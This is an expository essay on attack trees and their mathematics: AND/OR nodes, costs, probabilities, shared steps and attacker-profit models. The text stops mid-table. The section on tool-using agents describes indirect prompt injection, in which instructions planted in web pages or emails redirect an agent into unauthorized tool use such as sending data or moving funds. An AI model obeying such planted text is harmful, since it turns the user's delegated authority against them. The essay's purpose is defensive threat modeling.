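# Attack trees for tool-using language model agents and what they can quantify

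## Attack trees and agents with tools

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into the steps that would achieve it. The goal is the root, at the top, and the different ways to reach it branch out below. Each of these is broken down in the same way until the analyst sees no need to go further. The actions at the ends of the branches are called leaves, or basic attack steps. The analyst can attach a value to each leaf, such as what the step would cost the attacker, and use these to calculate a value for the goal. Security engineers have drawn attack trees for ordinary computer systems since the 1990s. More recently, researchers have tried them on AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, often with access to someone's email, files or money.

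### Schneier's safe

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method using a safe, which is the usual teaching example. To open the safe, an attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. The root is an OR node because any one of these is enough. Further down the tree, overhearing the combination is an AND node because it requires all of its children. The attacker has to listen in on a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination during it.

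The simplest values to put on the leaves are "possible" and "impossible". An OR node is possible if any child is possible, and an AND node is possible only if every child is. This calculation is called bottom-up because it works from the leaves to the root. In Schneier's illustration, the only possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner for the combination. Similar rules apply to other yes-or-no properties, such as whether an attack needs special equipment or breaks the law.

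Costs need different rules. An OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child, because the attacker can choose. An AND node takes the sum of its children's costs, because the attacker has to pay for all of them. If the contents of the safe are worth $100,000, the owner can rule out every attack that costs more than that, provided the attackers are motivated by money. They may have other motives, and Schneier insists that a tree is only useful together with some knowledge of who is attacking. Organized criminals can afford expensive attacks and will risk jail, while bored graduate students mostly won't bribe or blackmail anyone.

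What the calculation is good for shows best when somebody adds a countermeasure. In Schneier's tree, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. Suppose the owner pays that person more, so that a successful bribe would now take $80,000. The cost of the goal does go up, but only to $60,000, because at that point another path becomes the cheapest (presumably, Schneier says, hiring thugs to do some threatening). The calculation is just a minimum taken twice:

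- before the raise, min($20,000, $60,000) = $20,000
- after the raise, min($80,000, $60,000) = $60,000

So the bribe became $60,000 more expensive, but the safe became only $40,000 more expensive to open. Raising the price of the bribe further would not make the safe any more expensive to open unless hiring thugs also became more expensive. This is easy to miss when looking at one weakness at a time. Schneier warns that the figures are invented, and anyone building a real tree would have to find out how much a countermeasure changes the price of a step.

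The idea predates 1999. Risk analysts were using tree-shaped diagrams by the 1960s, as Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer note in *Computational Aspects of Attack–Defense Trees*. The best known are fault trees, which engineers use to trace a system's failure back to failures of its parts. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) credits Weiss, in 1991, with the first graphical technique for modeling attacks, followed by Amoroso in 1994, and traces the name "attack tree" to a 1998 paper by Salter and colleagues. The survey covers more than 30 related methods. Adapting trees from accidents to attacks meant accounting for an adversary who looks for the easiest way to make the system fail.

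### Adding defenses and order

Schneier's tree contains only the attacker's actions, and a countermeasure appears as a change in the cost of a leaf. An attack-defense tree gives the countermeasure its own node, and further nodes can show attacks on it. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a data center whose staff log in with passwords. An attacker can try dictionary words, and the company can respond by requiring strong passwords. People can't remember strong passwords, so they write them on sticky notes, which the attacker can look for.

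With yes-or-no values, an attack that faces a countermeasure succeeds when the attack is possible and the countermeasure fails. Finding the note defeats the strong password, which makes that branch possible again. The calculation then continues up the tree as before, so a defense can work perfectly and still leave the goal within reach if the attacker can use another branch.

The other common addition is the SAND node, short for "sequential AND", which needs all of its children in a fixed order. Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues (2015), in *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction*, illustrate it with an attacker who wants full control of a file server. On one route, the attacker must first gain an ordinary user's access and then exploit a local flaw to take over the machine. On another, the attacker exploits flaws in two pieces of the login software in either order, so a plain AND node is enough.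 Both kinds of node add up their children's monetary costs, but the time they take can differ. If one step takes three hours and another takes two, the sequence takes five hours, while an attacker who can run both at once finishes in three.

People confuse AND and OR, particularly when they write a tree as an indented list. *Attack Trees* (Shostack, 2014), a chapter of a textbook on threat modeling, shows an outline in which "attack voting equipment" has two entries below it, "gather knowledge" and "gain insider access". The attacker needs both, in that order, but a reader can't tell that from the outline. If we assign the entries invented prices of $10,000 and $50,000, the goal costs $60,000 when read as AND, but only $10,000 when read as OR.

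### What an agent adds

*AttriGuard* (2026), a paper on defending agents, defines an agent as a language model that chooses what to do next, plus a set of tools, such as a web browser or an email client, that query or change things outside the model. The agent works in a loop that starts when a user gives it a task. The model produces a tool call, which names a tool and supplies the details, such as an address and the text of a message. Software runs the call and adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model takes in before its next step. The loop ends when the model produces an answer without a tool call.

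Three other parts matter for security. Permissions determine what the tools may access or change, and on whose authority. An agent that can delete a calendar poses a different risk from one that can only read it. Memory carries text from one step or session into later ones. Untrusted input, which is text written by strangers, makes up much of what the agent reads. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish agents from chatbots by the same three parts: agents hold delegated authority, keep state, and process web pages, tickets and emails that may contain instructions meant for the agent rather than its user.

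Those planted instructions are the main attack in most agent trees. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the system. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read while working for somebody else, such as a web page or an email, and the instructions redirect the agent. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes this as a mismatch of authority. The author of a web page has the right to decide what the page contains, but not what a visitor's agent does next.

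Ordinary software can often keep instructions and data separate, but many applications built on language models put the developer's instructions and a stranger's text into one stretch of natural language. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traces prompt injection to the lack of any reliable way to keep the two apart. Memory makes the problem worse because, as *AgentSys* (2026) points out, when a simple agent appends each result to its context, an injected instruction remains there for every later step of the task. A single injection can therefore cause damage much later, during a different action.

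An attacker usually needs both a way to influence the system and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls these the "source" and the "sink". For example, a web page with hidden instructions is a source, and a tool that sends messages to third parties is a sink. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same string of text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. They call the worst pattern the confused deputy, an old term in computer security. The user gives the agent some authority, and the attacker's text gets the agent to use it on the attacker's behalf.

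An injection can sometimes lead to harm without any tool call, for example when it makes an agent write a false summary that a user believes. *PlanGuard* (2026) excludes such cases and covers only injections that trigger unauthorized tool use, such as deleting files or transferring funds, on the grounds that these carry a much higher risk of irreversible damage.

In a tree for those attacks, the harmful outcome is an AND node with two children, a redirected agent and a tool that can do the damage. A defender who makes either child impossible prevents the outcome, but neither is easy to rule out. OpenAI wrote in a December 2025 blog post, reported by Fortune (2025), that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". The defender can also restrict the tools, and OpenAI recommends designing systems so that a successful manipulation can do only limited harm. For instance, when ChatGPT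 is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, a check is meant to catch this and either ask the user to confirm or block the transmission. But an email assistant that can't send email is much less useful. Both leaves therefore fall somewhere between possible and impossible, which is why people start to want numbers.

Some of those numbers can come from red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. The attackers may be people or machines. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train language models to attack its browser agent, then trains the agent to resist the new kinds of attack they find.

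### Four kinds of number

A leaf can have a grade, a score, a probability or a sum of money as its value. These don't support the same arithmetic, but software will add or multiply any of them once they are entered as numbers in a spreadsheet.

| Kind of number | Example on a leaf | At an AND node | At an OR node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal rating | Skill the step requires: low, moderate or high | The highest rating among the steps | The lowest rating among the options |
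| Composite score | Severity of a software flaw, from 0 to 10 | No rule follows from how the score is built | The highest score, as a ranking only |
| Probability | Chance that the step succeeds if somebody tries it | The product, if the steps are independent | The highest child if the attacker gets one try; more if the attacker can try several |
| Money | What the step costs the attacker | The sum | The cheapest child |

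An ordinal rating places high above moderate without measuring the gap between them. This distinction goes back to *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which classified measurements by what stays the same when the numbers change in a permitted way. An ordinal scale permits any relabeling that keeps the order, so adding the labels can give contradictory results. Suppose one attack path has two steps of moderate difficulty, and another has one low and one high. If the grades are labeled 1, 2 and 3, both paths total 4. With 1, 2 and 10, the second path is much harder, 11 against 4. With 1, 5 and 6, the first path is harder, 10 against 7. All three labelings express the same expert judgment. Comparing the paths by their hardest step uses only the order, so the second path is harder under every labeling.

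Stevens conceded that researchers routinely average ordinal data and often get useful results, but he warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Statisticians have also criticized the scale types themselves. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who use them ignore both the early criticisms and decades of later work in data analysis. That is a fair reason not to treat the scale types as strict rules, but it doesn't justify a ranking of attacks that reverses when someone picks different labels.

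Composite scores are harder to judge because they come from a formula that does arithmetic on several ratings. The most relevant here is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public standard for scoring the severity of software flaws. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) explains how the committee behind version 3 made its main formula. The members described a set of real flaws, sorted them into five severity levels, gave each level a target range of scores, and then built an equation with eight inputs to place the flaws in those ranges.

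Mell and colleagues at NIST, the US standards agency, tested how well the CVSS formula matches expert judgment. They had 12 of the committee's experts compare 66 types of flaw that cover 90% of the entries in the national vulnerability database. They then looked for the scores closest to CVSS's own that would fit the experts' combined judgment perfectly. The CVSS scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. This is good evidence that the formula reproduces its maintainers' judgment of severity, as it was meant to. The comparison didn't include how often attackers use a flaw or what the damage costs, so it provides no evidence about either. CVSS scores also aren't probabilities, and adding the scores of two flaws doesn't give their combined severity.

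Even the ranking is uncertain near the boundaries between categories. *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities*, from CERT/CC, a security coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, considers a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.9, just below the 9.0 threshold for "critical". The CVSS specification allows an error of half a point either way. If the errors follow a bell curve, CERT/CC estimates that the flaw has about a 60% chance of being "high" and a 40% chance of being "critical".

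Probabilities allow real calculation, on conditions. If two steps each succeed half the time and are independent, both succeed a quarter of the time. If one weakness in the model decides both, so that whatever fools it at the first step also fools it at the second, the answer is a half. Kordy and colleagues note in their survey that bottom-up calculation handles the cost, time and skill of an attack directly, while probability needs an extra assumption such as independence of all the leaves. An agent strains that assumption, because the same model may stand behind several leaves. (Costs have a difficulty of their own with shared steps, single actions that serve several branches, since the attacker may need to pay for them only once.)

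Schneier lists the probability that an attack succeeds and the probability that anyone tries it as separate values for a leaf. Tests of agents measure only the first, usually as the attack success rate, which is the share of test attempts that reach the attack's stated goal. For example, OpenAI reports that a 2025 attack on ChatGPT, delivered by email, worked in 50% of tests when the user made one particular request about the day's emails. Estimating how often a real attacker would send such an email, and how often a real user would then make that request, requires other evidence.

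Money supports the widest range of calculations. Dollars have a true zero and equal steps, so one can add them, subtract them, and call $60,000 three times $20,000. One can also multiply them by a probability. A 10% chance of losing $500,000 is an expected loss of $50,000, which a manager can compare with the price of a countermeasure. But a dollar figure is ambiguous unless it is clear whose money it measures. Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012), in *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees*, point out that "What are the costs?" can't be answered until someone specifies the attacker's costs or the defender's, and then the minimum, the maximum or the average. The $60,000 on Schneier's safe tree is what a break-in costs the burglar, and the tree doesn't include the owner's loss.

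### Two uses for a tree

An attack tree for an agent might be used for either of two purposes, and evidence that it serves one isn't evidence that it serves the other. The more modest purpose is to organize tests. Shostack advises analysts to mark nodes that a mitigation prevents rather than delete them, so that others can see that someone considered the attack and can test whether it really is impossible. A red team could work through an agent's tree in the same way, leaf by leaf, without assigning any numbers. The tree is useful for this purpose if it leads the team to attacks it would otherwise have missed.

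The more ambitious use of an attack tree is to make decisions, such as whether to pay for human approval of every transfer or to take the payment tool away from the agent. Those decisions need the right kind of numbers, and the numbers can't be guesses. CERT/CC holds that quantified measures are more useful when the data exist and the people involved agree on how to measure. It also holds that the management of ordinary software flaws meets neither condition, even after decades of practice. Do the numbers on an agent's tree meet either one?

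## What the theory proves about calculating with a tree

Researchers have proved when correct numbers on a tree's leaves give a correct number at the root, but no theorem can supply the leaf numbers for an agent's tree. The ordinary calculation usually gives the right answer when every step appears in only one place in the tree. When one step serves several branches, this calculation can give a wrong answer, and the right one can take much longer to find.

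### A tree as a list of attacks

Schneier explained the calculation by example, without defining exactly what a tree means. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) proposed that a tree means a set of attacks, where each attack is a collection of basic steps. Two trees that contain the same attacks have the same meaning, even if the analysts grouped the steps under different headings.

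One example is a tree of ways to get a free lunch at a restaurant. One branch, eating and running, is an AND node because the diner has to order a meal and leave without paying. Leaving is an OR node because the diner can climb out of the bathroom window or run. This branch therefore contains two of the tree's six attacks, {order, window} and {order, run}.

Two rules turn any tree into such a list. An OR node pools the attacks of its children. An AND node merges one attack from each child, in every possible combination. Each merged attack is a multiset, a set in which the same item can appear more than once, so an attack that requires ordering twice is different from one that requires ordering once.

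An attribute such as cost then needs two operators. The AND operator combines the values of the steps within an attack, and the OR operator combines the values of the different attacks. For the cost of the cheapest attack, AND is addition and OR is the minimum. The value of the tree is defined as the value of its list of attacks, which in this example is found by adding up the costs of the steps in each attack and taking the smallest total.

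The list of attacks can get very long. Suppose an attacker has to do 20 things, and there are two ways to do each. The tree has only 40 leaves, which give 2²⁰ possible attacks, just over a million. The bottom-up calculation avoids listing them by taking the minimum of each pair and adding up the 20 results.

### The distributive law

Mauw and Oostdijk worked out when this shortcut gives the same answer as the list. The order and grouping of the terms mustn't matter, which is true of addition, minimum and maximum. The two operators must also obey the distributive law:

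x AND (y OR z) = (x AND y) OR (x AND z)

In the restaurant example, the left side is the tree as drawn, with ordering followed by either the window or running. The right side is the list of two attacks. If the law holds, an analyst can multiply out the tree one node at a time, as in school algebra, without changing its value. Only the list is left at the end, so the tree and the list have the same value.

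Minimum cost passes, because x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z). With invented prices of $10 to order, $50 for the window (torn clothes, say) and $20 to run:

- from the tree, 10 + min(50, 20) = $30
- from the list, min(10 + 50, 10 + 20) = $30

Minimum skill also passes. It takes the maximum at AND nodes and the minimum at OR nodes. If the three steps have grades of 1, 3 and 2, the tree gives max(1, min(3, 2)) = 2 and the list gives min(max(1, 3), max(1, 2)) = 2.

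Schneier's yes-or-no attributes also obey the law. The operators for "Does it need special equipment?" are those for "Is it possible?" swapped, because the goal needs equipment only if every alternative does. (The online copy of the paper appears to have the two pairs the wrong way round.)

Mauw and Oostdijk also give an attribute that looks reasonable but fails, the cost of defending against every attack. The defender can stop one attack by blocking the step that is cheapest to block, so the AND operator is the minimum. The defender has to stop all the attacks, so the OR operator is addition. Suppose the restaurant can take payment in advance for $500, bar the window for $300 or put somebody at the door for $400. Taking payment in advance blocks the "order" step, since nobody can then eat before paying.

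- from the tree, min(500, 300 + 400) = $500
- from the list, min(500, 300) + min(500, 400) = $700

Mauw and Oostdijk conclude that no bottom-up calculation of this attribute is consistent with their definition. But $500 is the sensible answer here, because taking payment in advance stops both attacks. The $700 comes from choosing a defense for each attack separately, when one purchase would stop both. When the distributive law fails, the answer depends on how the tree is drawn, though one of the drawings may still give the right answer.

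Kordy and colleagues later found that the theorem also requires the OR operator to be idempotent, which means that combining a value with itself returns the same value. Listing the same attack twice under an OR node gives the attacker nothing new, so it shouldn't change the node's value. The minimum is idempotent, since min(5, 5) = 5, but ordinary addition isn't.

A similar problem comes up when an analyst filters a tree by cost. The owner of Schneier's safe could rule out every attack that costs more than $100,000 by checking one node at a time, because a step over that limit can't be part of an attack under it. But an analyst who looks for attacks that cost more than $1,000 by deleting every cheaper node will lose an attack made up of two $600 steps.

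Mathematicians call a pair of operators that obeys these laws a semiring, and the term is common in this literature. Most research on calculating with attack trees still follows Mauw and Oostdijk's approach, according to *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025).

### Adding a second player

An attack-defense tree has two players. Kordy and colleagues call the player whose goal is at the root the proponent and the other the opponent, so either the attacker or the defender can be the proponent. A node can have any number of children that belong to the same player and break down its goal, as well as one child that belongs to the other player and counters it. The countering node can also have children of both kinds.

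In the data center example, the defender hires a security guard. The attacker can counter this by bribing the guard, stealing the keys, or overpowering the guard, which requires both outnumbering the guard and bringing weapons. The defender can counter all three by installing video cameras.

An attribute now needs six operators: an OR and an AND for each player, plus one for a countered action of the proponent and one for a countered action of the opponent. If the attacker is the proponent and we want the attacker's minimum cost, they are:

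| Kind of node | Operator | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's OR | Minimum | The attacker needs only one option |
| Attacker's AND | Sum | The attacker needs every part |
| Defender's OR | Sum | Any one option protects the defender, so the attacker must defeat them all |
| Defender's AND | Minimum | The defense needs every part, so the attacker can defeat the cheapest |
| Attacker's action, countered | Sum | The attacker pays for the action and for defeating the countermeasure |
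| Defender's action, countered | Minimum | The attacker takes the cheapest way around it |

The defender's two operators are the same sum and minimum that failed in the restaurant example. They are sound here because Kordy and colleagues list the ways one player can win, rather than picking a response to each of the other player's moves separately.

In a worked example, an attack takes two steps that cost 5 and 7, and the defender has a countermeasure that the attacker can defeat for 6. The defender's action has an infinite cost because the attacker can't perform it. The attack then costs (5 + 7) + min(∞, 6) = 18. If the attacker had no way to defeat the countermeasure, the total would be infinite.

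If the tree lists the first step twice under the same AND node, the same calculation gives 5 + 5 + 7 + 6 = 23. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the second mention means, so Kordy and colleagues define several semantics, or rules for deciding when two trees describe the same scenario. The propositional semantics treats the tree as a logical formula. "A and A and B" means the same as "A and B", so the trees with and without the repeated step are equivalent. The multiset semantics of Mauw and Oostdijk counts the repetition, so the trees are different. Another version allows an action to be ineffective, partly effective or fully effective.

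Kordy and colleagues illustrate the choice with an attacker who has to open three doors with the same key. The number of doors doesn't affect whether the attack is feasible, but it does affect how long the attack takes. They call an attribute compatible with a semantics if equivalent trees always get equal values. Adding up costs is compatible with the multiset semantics but not with the propositional one, under which equivalent trees can get different totals, such as the 18 and the 23. An analyst therefore has to decide whether repetition counts before calculating anything.

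### Two kinds of probability

Let p and q be the probabilities that two steps succeed, and suppose that the steps are independent, meaning that the success or failure of one doesn't change the chance of the other. Then:

- both succeed with probability p × q
- at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), which is the same as p + q − pq
- if the second "step" is a countermeasure to the first, the attack succeeds with probability p × (1 − q)

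The last formula follows from taking a countered attack to mean that the attack works and the countermeasure doesn't. If an attack works half the time and the countermeasure works 80% of the time, the attack gets through 10% of the time. If the attacker can defeat the countermeasure half the time, the countermeasure works only 40% of the time, and the attack gets through 30% of the time.

At an OR node, "the probability of an attack" can mean the probability that the attack most likely to succeed does so, which uses the maximum, or the probability that any attack succeeds, which uses the second formula above. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, calculate the maximum for a thief who wants somebody's PIN. The thief can steal a notebook that contains it, with a 7% chance of success, or carry out a two-step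 cryptographic attack, with a chance of 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.95%. The maximum is therefore 7%. A thief who tried both would succeed 1 − 0.93 × 0.9905 = 7.9% of the time.

The gap grows with the number of options. If there are ten independent ways in and each works 10% of the time, the most likely attack has a 10% chance of success, but an attacker who tries all ten has a 65% chance. The 10% figure is right for an attacker who gets only one attempt, but 65% is probably closer to the truth for an agent that reads email from anyone.

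The probability of the likeliest attack obeys the distributive law, but the probability that any attack succeeds doesn't. Suppose an attack needs x and either y or z, and each step works half the time. Calculating from the tree gives a probability of success of ½ × ¾ = 3/8. Calculating from the list of attacks gives 1 − (¾)² = 7/16 if {x, y} and {x, z} are treated as independent attacks that each work a quarter of the time. The tree calculation is right, because the list calculation counts one attempt at x as two. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues note that this probability falls outside the semiring theory, but that the bottom-up calculation still works for it on a tree without shared steps.

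*A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) defines the probability that an attack succeeds in a way that works for any tree. The definition takes every combination of successful and failed steps, keeps those that reach the goal and adds up their probabilities. This handles a step that serves several branches, but it still requires the different steps to be independent. Whether an agent's steps are independent has to be measured.

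### Steps that serve several branches

The calculations described so far are most reliable when each step has only one parent. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give a small tree for which the bottom-up calculation fails. The attacker must achieve two subgoals, the first through step a or b and the second through step b or c. Step a costs 3, step b costs 2 and step c costs 4.

The bottom-up calculation gives the first OR node a cost of min(3, 2) = 2 and the second a cost of min(2, 4) = 2, so the AND node gets 2 + 2 = 4. But the attacker can satisfy both OR nodes by doing b once, at a cost of only 2. The calculation counts b twice. It can't avoid this, because it passes up only the number 2 from each OR node, with no record of which step that cost came from.

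Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg give a more realistic example. An intruder must pass a turnstile and then a locked door to get into an office. A forged badge costs $100 and opens both. The intruder can instead distract the guard at the turnstile for $30 and follow an employee through the door for $80. The bottom-up calculation chooses the cheaper option at each barrier and gives $110, so it misses the cheapest attack, which is to forge the badge for $100.

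The bottom-up figure for minimum cost is the cost of a real attack, possibly with some steps counted more than once. It can therefore be too high, making the system look more expensive to attack than it is, but never too low. Probabilities can be wrong in either direction. In the example with x, y and z, counting x twice overstated the probability of success. When two branches of an AND node both depend on the same step, counting it twice usually understates that probability.

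Counting a step twice does no harm if both of an attribute's operators are idempotent, since max(2, 2), for example, is 2. Suppose steps a, b and c in the tree require skill levels 3, 2 and 4. The bottom-up calculation gives max(min(3, 2), min(2, 4)) = 2, which is correct because b alone is enough. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that the bottom-up calculation is always correct if the operators are also absorbing, meaning that adding an unnecessary step to an attack never changes the result for the tree.

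The second condition is necessary because of attributes such as the greatest challenge an attacker might face, which uses the maximum for both operators. For example, a goal might require either a alone or both a and b, where a has difficulty 1 and b has difficulty 2. The attacker doesn't need b, so the answer should be 1, but the bottom-up calculation gives 2.

Minimum skill meets both conditions, and so does minimum time when an attacker can carry out steps in parallel. Trees with expert ratings on their leaves can therefore use the calculation that suits ordinal ratings, even when they contain shared steps.

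### Asking about one step at a time

For other attributes, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues convert the tree into a binary decision diagram, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the steps. For the tree with steps a, b and c, the first question might be whether the attacker does b. If so, the attacker reaches the goal. If not, the next question is whether the attacker does a. If the answer is no, the attack fails. If it is yes, the attack succeeds only if the attacker also does c.

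The calculation starts at the end of the flowchart. Reaching the goal has a value of 0, because there is nothing more to pay, and failure has a value of infinity. At each question, the attacker compares the value after "no" with the value after "yes" plus the price of the step:

- at c, min(∞, 0 + 4) = 4
- at a, min(∞, 4 + 3) = 7
- at b, min(7, 0 + 2) = 2

This gives the correct cost of 2. Each step appears at most once on any route through the flowchart, so its cost is never counted twice. The method can also list the few lowest-cost attacks in order, using a standard shortest-path algorithm. Here the second on the list is a and c together, with a cost of 7. A defender who ruled out b would therefore raise the attacker's minimum cost from 2 to 7.

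The same flowchart gives probabilities if one takes a weighted average at each question. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues assign steps a, b and c invented probabilities of 10%, 5% and 60%, and find that the most likely attack, a and c together, has a 6% chance of success. The flowchart gives the probability that at least one attack succeeds as 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.06 = 10.7%. The ordinary bottom-up formulas give 9.0% because they treat b as two independent steps.

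The drawback is that, in the worst case, the diagram grows exponentially with the number of steps. The order of the questions can greatly affect its size, but finding the best order is a hard problem, so software relies on rules of thumb.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding a successful attack with the fewest steps is NP-hard when branches can share steps, even if the tree has only AND and OR nodes. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is always fast, so there is probably no such algorithm for this one either. The proof shows that a method for finding the smallest attack could also solve satisfiability, the standard hard problem of whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Calculating semiring attributes in general is NP-hard for the same reason, although particular ones,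 such as minimum skill, are easy.

Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2026), in *Fixed-Parameter Tractable Inference for Discrete Probabilistic Programs, via String Diagram Algebraisation*, have since shown that a tree with only limited sharing is easier to calculate with. They measure this by treewidth, which is how far a graph is from being a true tree. If the treewidth stays below some fixed limit, the time to calculate the minimum cost grows only polynomially with the size of the tree. They know of no earlier algorithm with this guarantee for minimum cost. It is still unknown whether their algorithm is faster than existing methods in practice.

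Computing time probably won't be an obstacle for trees of ordinary size. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) reports tests of the harder task of finding every worthwhile trade-off between the attacker's cost and the defender's. For trees without shared steps, the bottom-up method took less than a second on average, even with several hundred nodes. For trees with shared steps, a method based on decision diagrams could handle up to 325 nodes in under 30 minutes. A hand-drawn tree for an agent is likely to be smaller than that.

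### One action or two

None of these algorithms can determine whether a step that appears twice is one action or two. In the office example, $110 would be correct if the turnstile and the door needed separate badges. Mauw and Oostdijk allow a node to have several parents to show that the attacker performs it several times, so $110 is correct under their interpretation.

At least three readings of a step with several parents are in use. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2024), in *Attack tree metrics are operad algebras*, contrasts the reading in which the attacker repeats the step for each parent with the one in which the step happens once and counts for all of them. Bossuat and Kordy (2017), writing about repetitions in attack-defense trees, seem to take a reading between these two. They build a list of candidate attacks from the leaves, then calculate a value for each attack. Each attack is a plain set,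 so a label that occurs twice in it counts once. For minimum cost this gives the same answer as the once-only reading, so the intruder pays $100.

The once-only reading is easier to work with because an analyst who means two badges can draw two leaves, "forge turnstile badge" and "forge door badge", and get $110. Under Mauw and Oostdijk's reading, an analyst who means one badge has to rearrange the tree until the badge appears only once, which is easy with three leaves but not with fifty.

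Whether two branches of an agent's attack tree should share a leaf can depend on the agent's memory. An injected instruction may stay in the agent's context for the rest of a task, as *AgentSys* pointed out. If one branch has the agent read a private file and another has it send an email, a single injection might serve both, and the tree should contain one shared leaf. If the email is sent in a later session that starts with an empty memory, the attacker may need a second injection. The label "inject instructions" would be the same in both cases, so whoever draws the tree needs to specify whether it refers to one injection or two.

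### Steps in order

An attacker may also have to carry out steps in order, such as planting an instruction before the agent makes the tool call that does the damage. A SAND node represents this order in the tree. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues add a third operator for these nodes, with its own distributive laws, and prove that the bottom-up calculation is still correct for ordered trees without shared steps.

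Shared steps cause more trouble in ordered trees than in unordered ones. In an example from the 2022 paper, a pickpocket can succeed through skill, by having fast fingers and walking next to the victim, or through luck, by walking next to the victim just before a traffic accident. Both branches need the walk, but its timing matters only in the second. Ordering requirements can also conflict. If the same step is both the first and the second child of a SAND node, it has to finish before it starts, so no attack can succeed. Decision diagrams don't help directly, because they record which steps the attacker takes but not their order.

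Researchers disagree on how to define some of the quantities calculated from a tree. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg counts four incompatible definitions of the minimum time for an attack in an ordered tree, which give different results on very small examples. He suspects this is because people tend to publish a definition together with an algorithm and shape the definition to suit the algorithm. Two programs that both report "minimum attack time" may therefore give different results without either having a bug.

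Methods do exist for particular attributes. *Attack time analysis in dynamic attack trees via integer linear programming* (2021) treats minimum time as an optimization problem. It gives every node a completion time, writes the ordering rules as constraints and uses a standard solver to find the earliest time the attacker can reach the goal.

Finding an efficient method that works for attributes in general on ordered trees with shared steps was an open problem in 2022, and it still appears to be. The 2025 paper on attack-defense trees with costs for both players leaves ordered behavior to future work, and the recent results on treewidth are for trees without ordering. The alternative is to list every successful attack together with the orders in which its steps can occur. This may be good enough for a tree with a dozen leaves, although Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues dismiss it as inefficient.

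## Economic models: attacker profit, defense budgets and uncertain inputs

The calculations in the previous section find the cheapest or most likely attack, but even a cheap attack may not be profitable. *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees* (Buldas, Laud and colleagues, 2006) combines several attributes to work out whether an attack is profitable. Analysts usually measure risk by adding up the expected losses from all threats, which requires a probability for each. This works for natural disasters and ordinary crime because there are enough past cases to estimate the probabilities. A targeted attack may happen only once, which leaves too few past cases for such an estimate. The paper instead predicts attacks by assuming a rational attacker, who attacks only if the expected profit is positive and picks the most profitable method.

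### Does the attack pay?

Their formula for the attacker's expected profit is:

Outcome = −Costs + p(Gains − π) − (1 − p)π⁻

- Costs are what the attacker spends on preparation, whether or not the attack works.
- p is the probability that the attack works.
- Gains are what the attacker earns if it works.
- π is the expected penalty after a successful attack, meaning the chance of getting caught times the penalty.
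- π⁻ is the expected penalty after a failed attack.

In their example, an attack costs $14,000 and has a 10% chance of earning $150,000. A successful attacker has a 1% chance of getting caught and paying $200,000, so π is $2,000. A failed attacker has a 10% chance of paying $10,000, so π⁻ is $1,000. The outcome is:

−14,000 + 0.1 × 148,000 − 0.9 × 1,000 = −$100

The attack loses money, so the model classes it as unlikely. But if the probability of success is 10.1% instead of 10%, the outcome is:

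−14,000 + 0.101 × 148,000 − 0.899 × 1,000 = +$49

Raising p by a tenth of a percentage point would reverse the verdict, as would cutting the attacker's costs by a little over $100. This example is unusually close to the break-even point of 10.07%. If the outcome were −$10,000, the estimate of p would have to be almost seven percentage points too low before the verdict changed. The rule treats −$100 and −$10,000 alike because it uses only the sign of the outcome. The attacker doesn't know p exactly either, and will act on a guess that may be higher than the defender's.

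### Choosing between two security packages

The formula also applies to a whole tree. Buldas and colleagues describe a software company that fears a "forestalling release", in which a competitor steals its code and gets a product to market first. The root is an AND node because the competitor must both steal the code and turn it into a product. Stealing the code is an OR node whose options are bribing a programmer, attacking over the network, and hiring a robber.

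Each leaf has its own costs, probability of success and expected penalties. At an AND node, costs add and probabilities multiply. The penalties after success also add, while the penalty after failure is an average over the different ways to fail. At an OR node, the attacker takes the option with the highest outcome, calculated as if each option alone earned the full $6 million that the release is worth. The outcome is −$561,000 for bribery, +$4,289 for the network attack and +$2,489,000 for robbery. Once the competitor also pays to develop the product, the robbery plan has an expected profit of $319,000.

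Two security firms each offer the company a package. Package X cuts the chance that the robber gets in from 50% to 25%. Package Y doubles the expected penalty for the break-in.

| Package | Price | Chance that the whole attack works | Attacker's outcome |
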